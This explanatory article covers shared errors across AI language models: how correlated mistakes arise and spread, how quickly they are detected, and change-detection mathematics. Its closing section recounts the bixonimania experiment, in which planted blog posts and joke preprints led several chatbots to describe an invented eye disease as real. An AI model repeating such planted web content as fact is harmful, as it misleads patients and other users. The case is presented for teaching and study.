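# How fast shared AI errors are detected and how fast they spread

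## What is a shared AI error, and when is it corrected in time?

A shared AI error is a mistake that many AI systems, or many uses of one system, make in the same way on the same kind of case. Most examples concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. People use these models to answer medical questions, write software, screen job applications and draft official documents. A model that has a fact wrong can pass the error to everyone who asks, through every product that runs on the model, whereas a pharmacist who misremembers the same fact misinforms only the customers of one shop. The harm depends heavily on how quickly someone notices and fixes the error, because more things come to depend on it in the meantime.

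Several wrong answers are a shared error only if they contain the same mistake. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports three attempts to get the same date from DeepSeek-V3, an openly available language model, which answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all of them wrong. Mistakes like these are easy to catch because anyone who asks twice sees that the answers differ. If the model had given the same wrong date three times, the repetition would have looked like confirmation.

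Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, put numbers on the difference. Suppose that one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their mistakes are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time (10% of 5%). If every mistake of the better model is also a mistake of the other, the figure is 5%, ten times as high, although neither model has become less accurate. In general, with error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between the errors, the rate at which both accept a false claim is

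p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

For the two models above, a correlation of 0.3 gives about 2.5%. Gorbett and colleagues call this event false agreement. Comparing the two models' answers doesn't reveal the error, because the answers match.

### Where shared errors come from

The most obvious source of shared errors is one model with many users. In the government-commissioned *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that a small number of models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. They describe this reliance as creating single points of failure, because a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it, in several sectors at once. They add that developers and regulators struggle to keep track of everything a given model supports.

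Models that different companies built separately can also make errors at the same time, because the companies used the same data or similar methods. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) give the example of hospitals that each develop a dosage model from similar public data and then prescribe wrong doses at the same time. The researchers trained six models of different design on one set of Californian house prices and found that the errors of every pair correlated positively, with correlations above 0.7 for some pairs. They also warn that models are more closely linked when several organisations adapt one general-purpose "foundation" model to their own tasks and inherit its defects.

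One documented case is the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two papers from the 1950s, where scanning joined words from neighbouring columns, and to a later mistranslation from Farsi. When they gave language models snippets of the original papers to complete, GPT-2 did not produce the phrase, but GPT-3 consistently did. The error persisted in GPT-4o and in Claude 3.5, which comes from a different company. The phrase most likely entered the models through Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that many developers use for training.

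Models share some kinds of error more often than others. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined code in which models referred to nonexistent parts of the Rust programming language's libraries. Of the invented module names, 55% came from more than one model, compared with 25% of the other inventions. The paper suggests that the module names reflect gaps in training data, while the other inventions depend more on the individual request.

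The remaining source is copying, in which one system's output becomes another's input. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) simulated small communities in which language models wrote short articles from accurate and inaccurate accounts of the same facts. In one version, each round's articles were added to the source material for the next round. In the other, outside material of matched length was added instead. By the fifth round, recirculation had raised the share of articles containing the complete false claim by 7.29 percentage points, even though explicit endorsement of the claim fell by 8.33 points. The models had recast the claim as reported or disputed but kept its details, which later articles could reuse. However, most of the outside sources carried the false account throughout, and when Liu blurred the false details in the recirculated articles, later models reproduced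 the error about as often as before. Under those conditions, copying added to the error already present in outside sources but did not sustain it alone.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest measurement, comparing over 350 models. Most of the data came from two public leaderboards that score models on fixed sets of multiple-choice questions. One was Helm, run at Stanford University, with 71 models and 14,042 questions. The other was from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, with 349 models and 12,032 questions. Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer.

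When two models both answered a Helm question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% expected by chance.

More accurate models were more alike in their errors. On Helm, when both models in a pair erred, they gave the same wrong answer about 13.5 points more often if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average, while having the same maker added only 2.2 points. On Hugging Face, accuracy added about 5 points, less than having the same company (6.6) or the same underlying architecture (7.6). In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their deviations from human ratings were also correlated.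 The models in this study are now old, but if the link with accuracy holds, newer models should give the same wrong answer more often when they err.

As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, some wrong answers are more tempting than others and some questions are harder. Two models could therefore pick the same wrong option more often than random choice would predict, even without any special connection. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed data from both leaderboards with a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each answer option. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative.

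These difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers, so if every model has the same blind spot, the method counts the question as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they could not distinguish the models' correlation from noise, but it reappeared as they added other companies' models. They do not settle whether the convergence on Helm is real. They conclude that some of the convergence on Hugging Face is real, because the models there cluster by maker and family rather than by the subject of the questions.

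The dispute over why models pick the same wrong answer matters less than it might seem for how long an error stays hidden. A user who checks one model against another gets the same false reassurance whether the cause is shared training data or a question that misleads every model.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) avoided the circularity by measuring difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts on 1,000 pairs with the majority view of 100 annotators. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected from independent judges. Differences in difficulty explained between 7% and 14% of the panel's shortfall against nine independent judges.

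Newer models also show this pattern. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that all of them failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is 5.2% of the problems, more than the 2.3% predicted by the correlations between pairs of models. The count is small, and failing the same problem is weaker evidence of a shared error than giving the same wrong answer, because an open mathematics question has many possible wrong answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions, while human forecasters typically show 0.1 to 0.3.

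### The stages of an error's life

The stages of a shared error are introduction, spread, detection, diagnosis, correction and clean-up. *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling* tested five chatbots on questions about HIV drugs. One of them, Doubao, advised a gap of two hours between the drug rilpivirine and an antacid. Clinical guidelines require four hours, and a shorter gap can make the drug less effective. The following case, invented along with its dates, shows an error of the same type at each stage.

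The error is introduced on 1 March, when a company updates a widely used assistant and it starts giving two hours, instead of the correct four, as the safe gap between a certain tablet and antacids.

During the spring the error spreads. Patients ask the assistant and follow its advice. A pharmacy chain whose app runs on the same model prints the two-hour figure on its leaflets, a clinic pastes it into a template for discharge letters, and a health website publishes an article that repeats it. The diffusion speed is the rate at which such copies and uses multiply, often given as a doubling time. Two hours is a believable figure and nobody falls ill that evening, so this is a silent error, one that produces a plausible result and no visible failure. The weakened treatment shows up only in blood tests some months later, and even then a doctor may blame the bad result on missed doses. The outcome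 delay is the time between a decision and the result that shows whether it was right.

A hospital pharmacist detects the error on 30 May when comparing a leaflet with the manufacturer's instructions. The detection latency, counted from the error's first appearance in use to the first time someone recognises it as an error, is 90 days. The company must then find the cause. The assistant may have retrieved an outdated web page, or the update may have changed what the model itself produces, and each cause needs a different repair. Engineers find the cause on 9 June, so the diagnosis time is ten days. A new version gives the right answer on 13 June. The correction time, which runs from recognition to the moment the error stops and includes diagnosis, is 14 days.

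Clean-up then begins. Someone has to find and repair any remaining copies and consequences by recalling the leaflets, changing the template, correcting the article and tracing the patients.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes a comparable sequence for AI companies that discover dangerous faults after release: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, then recovery and follow-up. It describes the process as a company would manage it, but in the invented case the company cannot correct anything until an outsider has spotted the mistake, and organisations it does not control are responsible for much of the clean-up.

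### What "in time" means

A correction comes in time if it stops the error before later decisions, software, records or models depend on it. Once they do, the error is embedded, and fixing the source no longer removes it. The same correction can be in time for one use but too late for another, so it helps to consider decisions, software, records and models separately.

People usually act on an answer before the error is corrected, because acting may take only minutes. An updated assistant answers new questions correctly, but a patient who received a wrong answer earlier has no reason to ask again. When many models share errors, the resulting decisions can add up, as a simulation of hiring shows. Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked applicants independently and at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would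 have received no interviews. When each firm ranked them with a language model drawn at random from a pool, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were no doubt poor fits for the job, but improving the models later would not reopen closed vacancies for anyone who had been ranked too low.

An error is embedded in infrastructure when it has entered things people use repeatedly without consulting the model again, such as program code, databases, forms and templates. The clinic's template still prints "two hours" after 13 June because nothing connects it to the assistant. Other organisations may also be running an older copy of the model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download and keep them, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that there is then no practical way to roll back access if a fault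 is found. Bengio and colleagues find repair after deployment difficult more generally, because changing a model that running services depend on disrupts operations and the measures now available to developers have limited effect.

An error enters training data when a developer collects text that contains it and trains a later model on that text. Repairing the first model changes neither the collected text nor the models already trained on it, which may belong to a competitor. The first company's next model may also learn the error again from old web pages. Developers can filter the text, but as Snoswell and colleagues observe, a filter that removed every mention of "vegetative electron microscopy" would also remove the articles explaining that the phrase is nonsense. In the invented case, if the health website corrects its article before the next large collection of web pages, that copy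 of the error does not reach the models trained on the collection. The correction still comes too late for the patients who read the article in April.

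## How do detection latency and diffusion speed combine?

A short formula combines how fast a shared error spreads with how long people take to notice and stop it. The formula is illustrative, and its inputs are round numbers, not measurements of a real error.

### Growth before and after the first report

Suppose people act on an AI system's wrong answer, and each decision has a chance p of leading someone to notice and report the error. On average, it takes about 1/p decisions to produce the first report, or 10,000 if p is 1 in 10,000. *Evaluating Hospital-Based Surveillance for Outbreak Detection in Bangladesh* applies the same reasoning to disease. If each case has an independent chance p of being detected, the chance of detecting at least one of s cases is 1 − (1 − p)ˢ. For an AI error with p at 1 in 10,000, that chance is 63% after 10,000 decisions and 95% after 30,000.

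The speed of the spread affects when the error reaches this count, but not the count itself. An error that starts with one decision needs about 13 doublings to reach 10,000 decisions. That takes 93 days if the number doubles every 7 days, but more than three years if it doubles every 90 days. The faster error therefore has a shorter detection latency, but it can still do more damage because it keeps growing after it is detected.

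The decision that leads to the first report may look fine until its result is known, so the report comes only after the outcome delay, D. Stopping the error then takes the correction time, L. If the number of affected decisions grows at a constant rate r throughout, it multiplies by e^(r(D + L)) in the meantime, where e is about 2.718 and r is 0.693 divided by the doubling time. The total when the error stops is about

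(1/p) × e^(r(D + L)).

With p at 1 in 10,000 and a correction time of 30 days, the totals are:

| Doubling time | Mistake visible at once (D = 0) | Mistake visible after 180 days (D = 180) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | about 195,000 | everyone the error can reach |
| 90 days | about 12,600 | about 50,000 |

For the fast error with the long delay, the formula gives over ten trillion decisions, which is impossible because the error would run out of new users first. If it can reach at most 100 million decisions, a 7-day doubling time takes it from 10,000 to that limit in about 93 days, halfway through the outcome delay. Real growth would slow somewhat earlier as fewer unaffected users remained, but the error would still have reached nearly everyone before the first bad result came in.

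The formula also shows how much a faster response reduces the total. Making mistakes ten times as likely to be reported cuts the total to a tenth at either speed. To achieve the same reduction, the delay would have to be 23 days shorter in the fast case and 299 days shorter in the slow case. When the slow error is visible at once, even an instant correction would reduce the total only from 12,600 to 10,000.

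### What outbreaks show about size at first detection

Epidemiologists face the same problem, because an infection spreads while nobody knows about it. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics*, derived a nearly identical formula. The expected number of cases at detection is about

d × R₀ᵍ / p,

where R₀ is the average number of people each case infects and g is the delay, counted in generations of infection. The extra term d is the number of detected cases needed to raise the alarm. It matters for AI errors too, since a company that waits for five matching reports before it investigates multiplies the total by five.

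Liu and colleagues checked the simulation behind the formula against the first COVID-19 outbreaks in the 50 US states, and it predicted the time to detection with an average error of about a week. They also estimated that routine testing of hospital patients in Wuhan would have revealed the outbreak only three days earlier, at about 2,300 cases instead of about 3,400.

The size of an outbreak at first detection can differ greatly from the average. In *The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics*, Czuppon, Schertzer and colleagues (2020) simulated the start of the Alpha variant of the coronavirus in Britain 10,000 times. They assumed that 25% of infections were identified, that laboratories sequenced 4.2% of those, and that samples were taken an average of seven days after infection. With those figures, p is about 1 in 95 and the simple formula gives 162 infections at first detection. The simulated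 average was 159, but the standard deviation was 158, and one outbreak in 20 exceeded 476 infections. If AI errors vary in the same way, errors that average 195,000 decisions would exceed about 580,000 in one case out of 20.

The simulations share most of the formula's assumptions, so the close match is stronger evidence that the algebra is correct than that the formula fits the real world. Czuppon and colleagues found that outbreaks that survive tend to be those that happened to start quickly. If an error keeps spreading, the growth rate measured in its first weeks may therefore be too high for the following months.

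Whether speed affects the count before the first report depends on how people find the error. Trapman and Bootsma (2008), in *A useful relationship between epidemiology and queueing theory*, studied a model in which each infected individual infects others at a rate λ and faces detection at a rate δ for as long as it remains infectious. The total number infected before detection then follows a geometric distribution, like the number of die rolls needed to get a six, with an average of about 1 + λ/δ. In this model, faster spread means more cases before detection. A wrong web page or faulty software fits the model better than a single decision does, because someone may notice it on any day it remains in use. With the same daily chance of discovery per copy, an error that doubles every 7 days would have about 13 times as many copies at first detection as one that doubles every 90 days.

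Speed matters even more if the timing of detection doesn't depend on how far an error has spread. To keep the mathematics manageable, *Optimal sampling frequency and site selection for wastewater and environmental surveillance* models an epidemic as equally likely to be detected however many people it has infected. An audit on a fixed date is similar. If it takes place 180 days after an error's first use, an error with a 90-day doubling time will have affected four decisions, while one with a 7-day doubling time will have affected 55 million.

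### When an update reaches everyone at once

Some errors don't spread from user to user at all. A company changes a model, and every product that runs on it has the error the same day. If the error then affects n decisions a day, the total by the time it stops is about

1/p + n(D + L).

Suppose n is 100,000 and, as before, p is 1 in 10,000 and the correction takes 30 days. If users can see the mistake at once, the total is about 3 million decisions. With an outcome delay of 180 days, it is about 21 million. Damage now grows in proportion to the delay, so each day saved reduces the total by 100,000 decisions, whether it comes early or late.

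More frequent reporting helps far less here than with a growing error. The first decision that leads to a report occurs within hours in any case, and a tenfold rise in p cuts the total by only 9,000 decisions. Almost all the damage happens while people wait for outcomes or for the repair.

One error can spread in both ways. In the invented case of the tablet and the antacid, the assistant gave the wrong interval for 104 days. If 500 people a day had asked about it, they would have received 52,000 wrong answers, and the number of leaflets, letters and web articles repeating the figure would have grown separately.

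The technical part of the correction time depends on the kind of repair. *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined systems that look up documents before they answer. It measured "correction lag", the time between an expert's correction and the point at which the system is ready to answer with it. Retraining took time, and cutting it short made the answers worse. A correction stored where the system could look it up took effect almost immediately. However, correction lag is measured only from when somebody supplies the right answer, so it leaves out much of the time spent on diagnosis.

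### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Machine-learning researchers study the outcome delay as the problem of delayed labels. A label is the true answer for a case, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. As *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) explains, most methods for detecting a change that harms a model's performance track which of its predictions were right or wrong, which requires labels.

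*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) shows how late outcome data can delay the detection of a model's errors. It uses a model trained to predict whether technology workers had sought treatment for a mental-health condition, and simulates a gradual change in which workers whose condition interfered with their jobs became less likely to seek help. Over about 33 simulated days, the share of the model's positive predictions that were right fell from 78% to below 70%. A monitor that received every outcome without delay raised its first alarm after about 10 days. With outcomes a week late, the first alarm came after about 17 days. With outcomes a month or a year late, the monitor raised no alarm before the simulation ended.

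A longer simulation might well have produced an alarm in the one-month case, so the result shows a delay rather than a permanent failure to detect the problem. The experiment also tested monitors that don't need outcomes because they look for unusual model inputs or outputs. These gave no reliable warning, since the workers' answers looked the same as before and only their link with treatment had changed.

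Whether a delay is long depends on how quickly conditions change. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) divides the label delay by the time over which the data change. It treats a ratio of 0.25 as safe, 1 as borderline and 2 as unsafe, because at 2 the labels describe conditions that no longer exist. These values are experimental settings, not measured thresholds. Similarly, in the growth formula, dividing D + L by the doubling time gives the number of doublings before the error stops. A delay of 210 days allows 30 doublings in the fast case and 2.3 in the slow one.

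Slow detection can also lead people to count undetected errors as evidence that a system works. Researchers who predict software defects, for example, often treat a code change as sound if nobody has found a fault in it after a set waiting period. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) cites earlier work in which defects took from one day to over 11 years to discover, with medians typically near or below 90 days. A 90-day wait would therefore typically catch about half the defects or more, and the code changes that caused the rest would be recorded as sound.

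A delay that is the same for every case makes the measured error rate out of date but doesn't otherwise distort it. Outcomes that never arrive are a worse problem. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, point out that lenders and medical screening programmes see outcomes only for the people they accept, so the model's own decisions determine which outcomes are seen. A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. If the error is rejecting good applicants, p is therefore close to zero and the outcome delay is infinite.

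Prati and de Faria fill in such missing outcomes with the model's own estimates of each answer's probability. In their tests, this correction worked only partly for several performance measures. The remaining bias depends on how far the estimates are from the true frequencies, so the estimates are poor substitutes when the model is confidently wrong.

### How many outcomes reveal a change

In the cases so far, a single report was enough to expose the error. But many errors can't be recognized from a single case. A treatment sometimes fails even when the advice was right, so one failure proves little, and the error shows only as a higher failure rate. The theory of quickest change detection deals with how soon someone watching a series of outcomes can tell a real rise in the failure rate from chance.

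In 1954, the British statistician E. S. Page proposed CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), a widely used rule that keeps a running score. An outcome raises the score if it is more probable under the higher failure rate and lowers it if it is more probable under the normal rate, but the score never falls below zero. An alarm goes off when the score passes a set threshold. A low threshold gives quick alarms but many false ones.

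Suppose the normal failure rate is 1% and an error raises it to 5%. A failure is then five times as probable as before, so it adds the natural logarithm of 5, or 1.61, to the score. A success is slightly less probable, so it subtracts 0.04. At the normal rate, the successes subtract more than the failures add, so the score keeps falling back to zero, but at the higher rate it rises by about 0.04 per outcome on average.

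That average climb is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily one can tell two patterns of outcomes apart. For a failure rate that changes from q₀ to q₁, it is

K = q₁ ln(q₁/q₀) + (1 − q₁) ln((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)).

The American mathematician Gary Lorden, whose work Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) survey in *Beyond boundaries*, proved in 1971 that there is a limit to how fast any such rule can be. If γ is the average number of checks between false alarms, even the best rule needs about

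ln γ / K

checked outcomes to detect the change in the worst case. The result holds for large γ, and Page's rule comes close to the limit. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, gives an intuitive reading: each outcome supplies K units of evidence on average, and a false-alarm limit of γ requires ln γ units before anyone should act.

With one false alarm per million checks, ln γ is 13.8. For a rise from 1% to 5%, K is 0.041 and detection takes about 335 checked outcomes. For a rise from 1% to 1.2%, K is only 0.00019 and detection takes about 73,000. The second increase is a twentieth of the size but needs over 200 times as many checks. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) describes the same pattern in markets, where faint changes take a long time to detect. Allowing only one false alarm per billion checks adds much less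 delay, raising the 335 to about 500.

A clinic that checks 100 outcomes a day would need a little over three days to find the large rise and about two years to find the small one. The outcome delay adds to both times. A small rise in a common failure can harm many people, so the errors that take longest to detect are not necessarily the least harmful.

These figures are a best case, as Itkin's experiment shows. Itkin tested programs that monitor a language model's output token by token (roughly word by word) for the start of an invented statement. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors caught the start less than a third of the time, and took 11 to 13 tokens when they did. Counting the misses, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Much of the gap between the actual and minimum delays arose because the detectors' scores used less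 than a quarter of the information in the signals they received.

In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues that companies should monitor deployed models with alarms of this kind. Xie also explains that the simplest version of the theory fits such models poorly because it treats outcomes as independent and assumes one steady state before the change and another after it. In practice, users adapt to earlier answers, retrieved documents change and companies update their models. These shifts can trigger false alarms or hide a real problem. An error present from the first day poses a different difficulty, because there is no earlier failure rate to compare it with.

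### Pooled reports and scattered reports

An error can be much easier to find when many organisations share it. If 50 clinics each check 100 outcomes a day and combine their data, they reach 73,000 outcomes in about two weeks, while one clinic alone would take two years. Combining the data doesn't cause more false alarms overall. At a rate of one per million checks, the combined data would produce a false alarm about every 200 days, the same total rate as 50 clinics working separately.

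Research on sensor networks supports this arithmetic. *Distributed Bayesian Quickest Change Detection in Sensor Networks* (2015) shows that a centre with access to every sensor's data can use the sum of their Kullback-Leibler divergences, while an isolated sensor can use only its own. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes the simplest version of the problem, in which the change affects all sensors at the same moment and their readings are otherwise independent. A faulty update to a shared model comes close to meeting the first condition. Fifty unrelated errors that began on different dates would be harder to find, even if failures rose by the same amount at each clinic.

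This advantage disappears if nobody combines the reports. Suppose an investigation starts only when one organisation has received five complaints about the same mistake. If all complaints go to one place, it starts after five complaints, or about 50,000 affected decisions at the usual p. If they go at random to 100 organisations, it takes about 117 complaints on average before one organisation has five. By then the error has affected almost 1.2 million decisions. With a 7-day doubling time, scattering the complaints delays the investigation by about a month.

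Users of AI products can easily end up in this position. The patient complains to the pharmacy, the applicant to the employer and the programmer to the maker of the coding tool, and none of them may know that all three products use the same model. Each organisation sees a few isolated complaints, which it can attribute to user mistakes.

Sharing also removes the comparison that would make the error visible. In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985) illustrated this problem with soft drinking water, which some researchers had linked to deaths from heart disease. Everyone in Scotland drank soft water, so a study comparing sick and healthy Scots could not have found the effect, if there was one. Researchers could recognise the possible effect only when they included other parts of Britain, where the water varied more.

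If every clinic uses the same model, comparing clinics cannot reveal the model's error because they all share it. The clinics can still compare results from before and after an update, but a bad winter or a change in the patients may affect results in the same way as a faulty model. They also need records from before the update, and those are useless if the older model had the same error.

### When reports are not independent

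The growth formula treats each decision as a separate chance of discovery, which is probably too optimistic for shared errors because of the false agreement that Gorbett and colleagues described. Suppose nine in ten reports would normally come from people who checked the answer against a second model. If that model repeats the mistake, p falls to a tenth of its usual value and the total rises tenfold.

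The chance of a report can also change during the episode. Trapman and Bootsma consider epidemics in which the first detection makes doctors more alert and the public more careful, which speeds up detection and slows infection. A public warning about an AI error could do the same before the company has a fix ready. The formula leaves out this effect, so it overstates the damage when warnings reach users quickly.

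If p, the chance that an affected decision leads to a report, varies between errors, its average understates how many decisions an error affects before someone reports it. Suppose that half of all errors have a p of 1 in 1,000 and the other half 1 in 100,000. An error then affects an average of 50,500 decisions before it is reported, whereas the average p of about 1 in 2,000 would suggest only 2,000. The errors that people rarely recognise account for almost all of the higher figure. A company that estimates p from the errors its users have reported will therefore tend to overestimate how quickly it would hear about the others.

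Estimating p after the event is also difficult. *Surveillance guidelines for disease elimination* estimates it from a rabies outbreak on Bali that probably went unnoticed for seven months. The best estimate is that each case had a 7% chance of detection, but the plausible range is 2% to 28%, so the formula's result also varies by a factor of 14. Trapman and Bootsma add that the rate of spread cannot be separated from the rate of detection using only the number of infectious cases at first detection, even with data from many outbreaks of one disease. If an AI error has affected many users by the day it is discovered, it may have spread fast, or it may have spread slowly while hardly anyone could recognise it.

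## How fast can a shared error spread?

A shared error can take anywhere from hours to years to reach people, depending on its route. A company's update to its model reaches users within hours or days. A new web page can enter chatbots' answers within days or weeks. People copy AI text and code into other work over weeks and months, and organisations adopt AI products over years.

### Updates and web pages

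ChatGPT and similar assistants run on the servers of the company that provides them. When the company replaces the model, each user's next message goes to the new version, so a new error reaches users without any action on their part. Companies often switch a small share of users first and the rest over the following hours or days. Business customers can often stay on an earlier version until they choose to move or the company retires it, so the error may reach their products later.

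ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, who sent about 18 billion messages a week, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025). The user count comes from OpenAI's records of consumer accounts, so a person with two accounts may be counted twice.

At that volume, even an error on a rare question comes up often. If one message in a million asks a question that the new version gets wrong, users receive about 2,600 wrong answers a day. If every answer leads to a decision and each decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a report, as in the earlier examples, the first report takes about four days. If only one message in 100 million asks the question, users receive 26 wrong answers a day and the first report takes over a year, although the update reached everyone just as quickly.

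Many chatbots also search the web, add text from the pages they find to the model's input, and base their answers on that text. A false page can therefore change an answer without any change to the model. Most of the delay comes from waiting for a search engine to find and index the page, which may take minutes for a large news site but weeks for a new blog. Chatbots from different companies can give the same wrong answer if they find the same page, even if their models learned from different data.

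This route reaches only people who ask about the subject, but for some subjects that is a large group. More than 230 million people ask questions about health and wellness each week, according to OpenAI figures reported by La Nación (2026). In the invented case of the tablet and the antacid, 500 people a day asked about the interval. If each asked once, that would be 3,500 people a week, or about one in 66,000 of the weekly total.

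### Copying and adoption

People spread a chatbot's answers by reusing them. A writer pastes a paragraph into an article, and other writers quote the article. A programmer accepts a suggested function, and other programs install the package that contains it. Someone usually has to decide to reuse the material at each step, so copying is slower than an update.

AI text now makes up much of what people publish online. In *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), the marketing firm Graphite ran an AI-writing detector on 65,200 English-language articles from Common Crawl, published between January 2020 and May 2025. The share classed as mainly AI-written reached about half in late 2024 and then levelled off. Detectors make mistakes, so the figure is approximate.

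Kobak, González-Márquez, Horvát and colleagues (2025) measured AI use in research papers without a detector. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, they searched over 15 million biomedical abstracts for words that language models favour, such as "delves". From the rise in these words above their earlier trend, they estimated that researchers had used language models on at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. This is a minimum because the method misses AI-assisted text that lacks those words. The estimate indicates how much published text a model's mistake could enter, not how many errors that text contains.

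Adoption by organisations is the slowest way for a shared error to spread. In the 2025 annual survey by Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, 20% of businesses with ten or more employees used at least one AI technology, up from 13.5% in 2024 and 8% in 2023. At that pace the share doubles about every 18 months. The survey also counts tools such as speech and image recognition, so not all of these firms use language models.

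Most adoption takes place before a given error exists, and it determines how many organisations the next faulty update will reach. A firm that signed up in 2024 receives an error introduced in 2026 as quickly as a firm that signed up the week before the error appeared. Adoption can also spread an existing error to new firms. If an error had gone unnoticed in every AI product from 2023 to 2025, the number of European firms exposed to it would have grown about two and a half times without any change to the products.

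### The bixonimania experiment

An experiment with an invented disease shows when an error appeared in web pages, chatbots and a journal. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, made up an eye condition called bixonimania, which supposedly turned the eyelids pink or dark and came from rubbing the eyes and from blue light from screens. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that she wanted to show her students, most of them in health subjects, how a language model can come to treat a passing mention on the web as a real disease. She expected models to give weight to universities and named researchers, so she invented those too.

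The experiment used two blog posts and two preprints, which are research papers posted online before peer review. Osmanovic Thunström filled the preprints with signs that they were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "the Lying Loser", and his university and its city do not exist. The text states that the entire paper is made up. The Star's *Bixonimania* (2026) recounts that the acknowledgements thank a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of a laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise, and that the funding comes from a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*. Even the disease's name should have alerted doctors, because "mania" is a psychiatric term.

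The abstracts look much more ordinary. The abstract of the preprint *Bixonimania* (2024) describes a randomised trial with fifty participants, in which one group received twelve hours of blue light a day for four weeks. Someone who read only the abstract would have missed most of the preprint's jokes.

The main events were:

| Date | Event | Days since first blog post |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2024 | Blog posts about the condition begin to appear | 0 |
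| 13 April 2024 | Copilot and Gemini describe it as real | 29 |
| 26 April 2024 | First preprint appears | 42 |
| 27 April 2024 | Perplexity gives a figure for how common it is | 43 |
| 6 May 2024 | Second preprint appears | 52 |
| 27 November 2024 | A journal article presents it as an emerging condition | 257 |
| March 2026 | ChatGPT gives contradictory answers about it | about two years |
| 30 March 2026 | The journal retracts the article | 745 |
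| 10 April 2026 | The preprints come down | 756 |

On 13 April, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light and, according to The Star, advised seeing an ophthalmologist. The preprint server received *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), by Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, two days later, on 15 April, so the preprints could not have caused these first answers. Some later accounts still credit the preprints with fooling the chatbots. Tangermann, in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, writes that models took up the condition within weeks of the fake studies' release.

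The blog posts alone were therefore enough, which Osmanovic Thunström had not expected because she had planted so few mentions. Because the word "bixonimania" was invented, a search for it in April 2024 could find little except the pages that she and her colleagues had written. A false claim about conjunctivitis would have had to compete with thousands of accurate pages, so 29 days may be close to the shortest time in which an error can spread from an obscure blog.

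The preprints may have added detail. On 27 April, the AI search engine Perplexity reported that the condition affected one person in 90,000. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), which had gone online the day before, gives the same rate in its abstract. If Perplexity took the number from there, it appeared in an answer within a day of the preprint going online. However, the title of one of the blog posts was a question about how many people suffered from bixonimania, so the number may have come from the blog instead.

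It is less clear how easily an ordinary patient would have encountered the fake diagnosis. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* notes that some of the recorded answers came from questions that named bixonimania. Others came from questions about eyelid discolouration and blue light. A question that names the disease suggests that it exists. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbot first offered conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions. It suggested bixonimania after she ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen.

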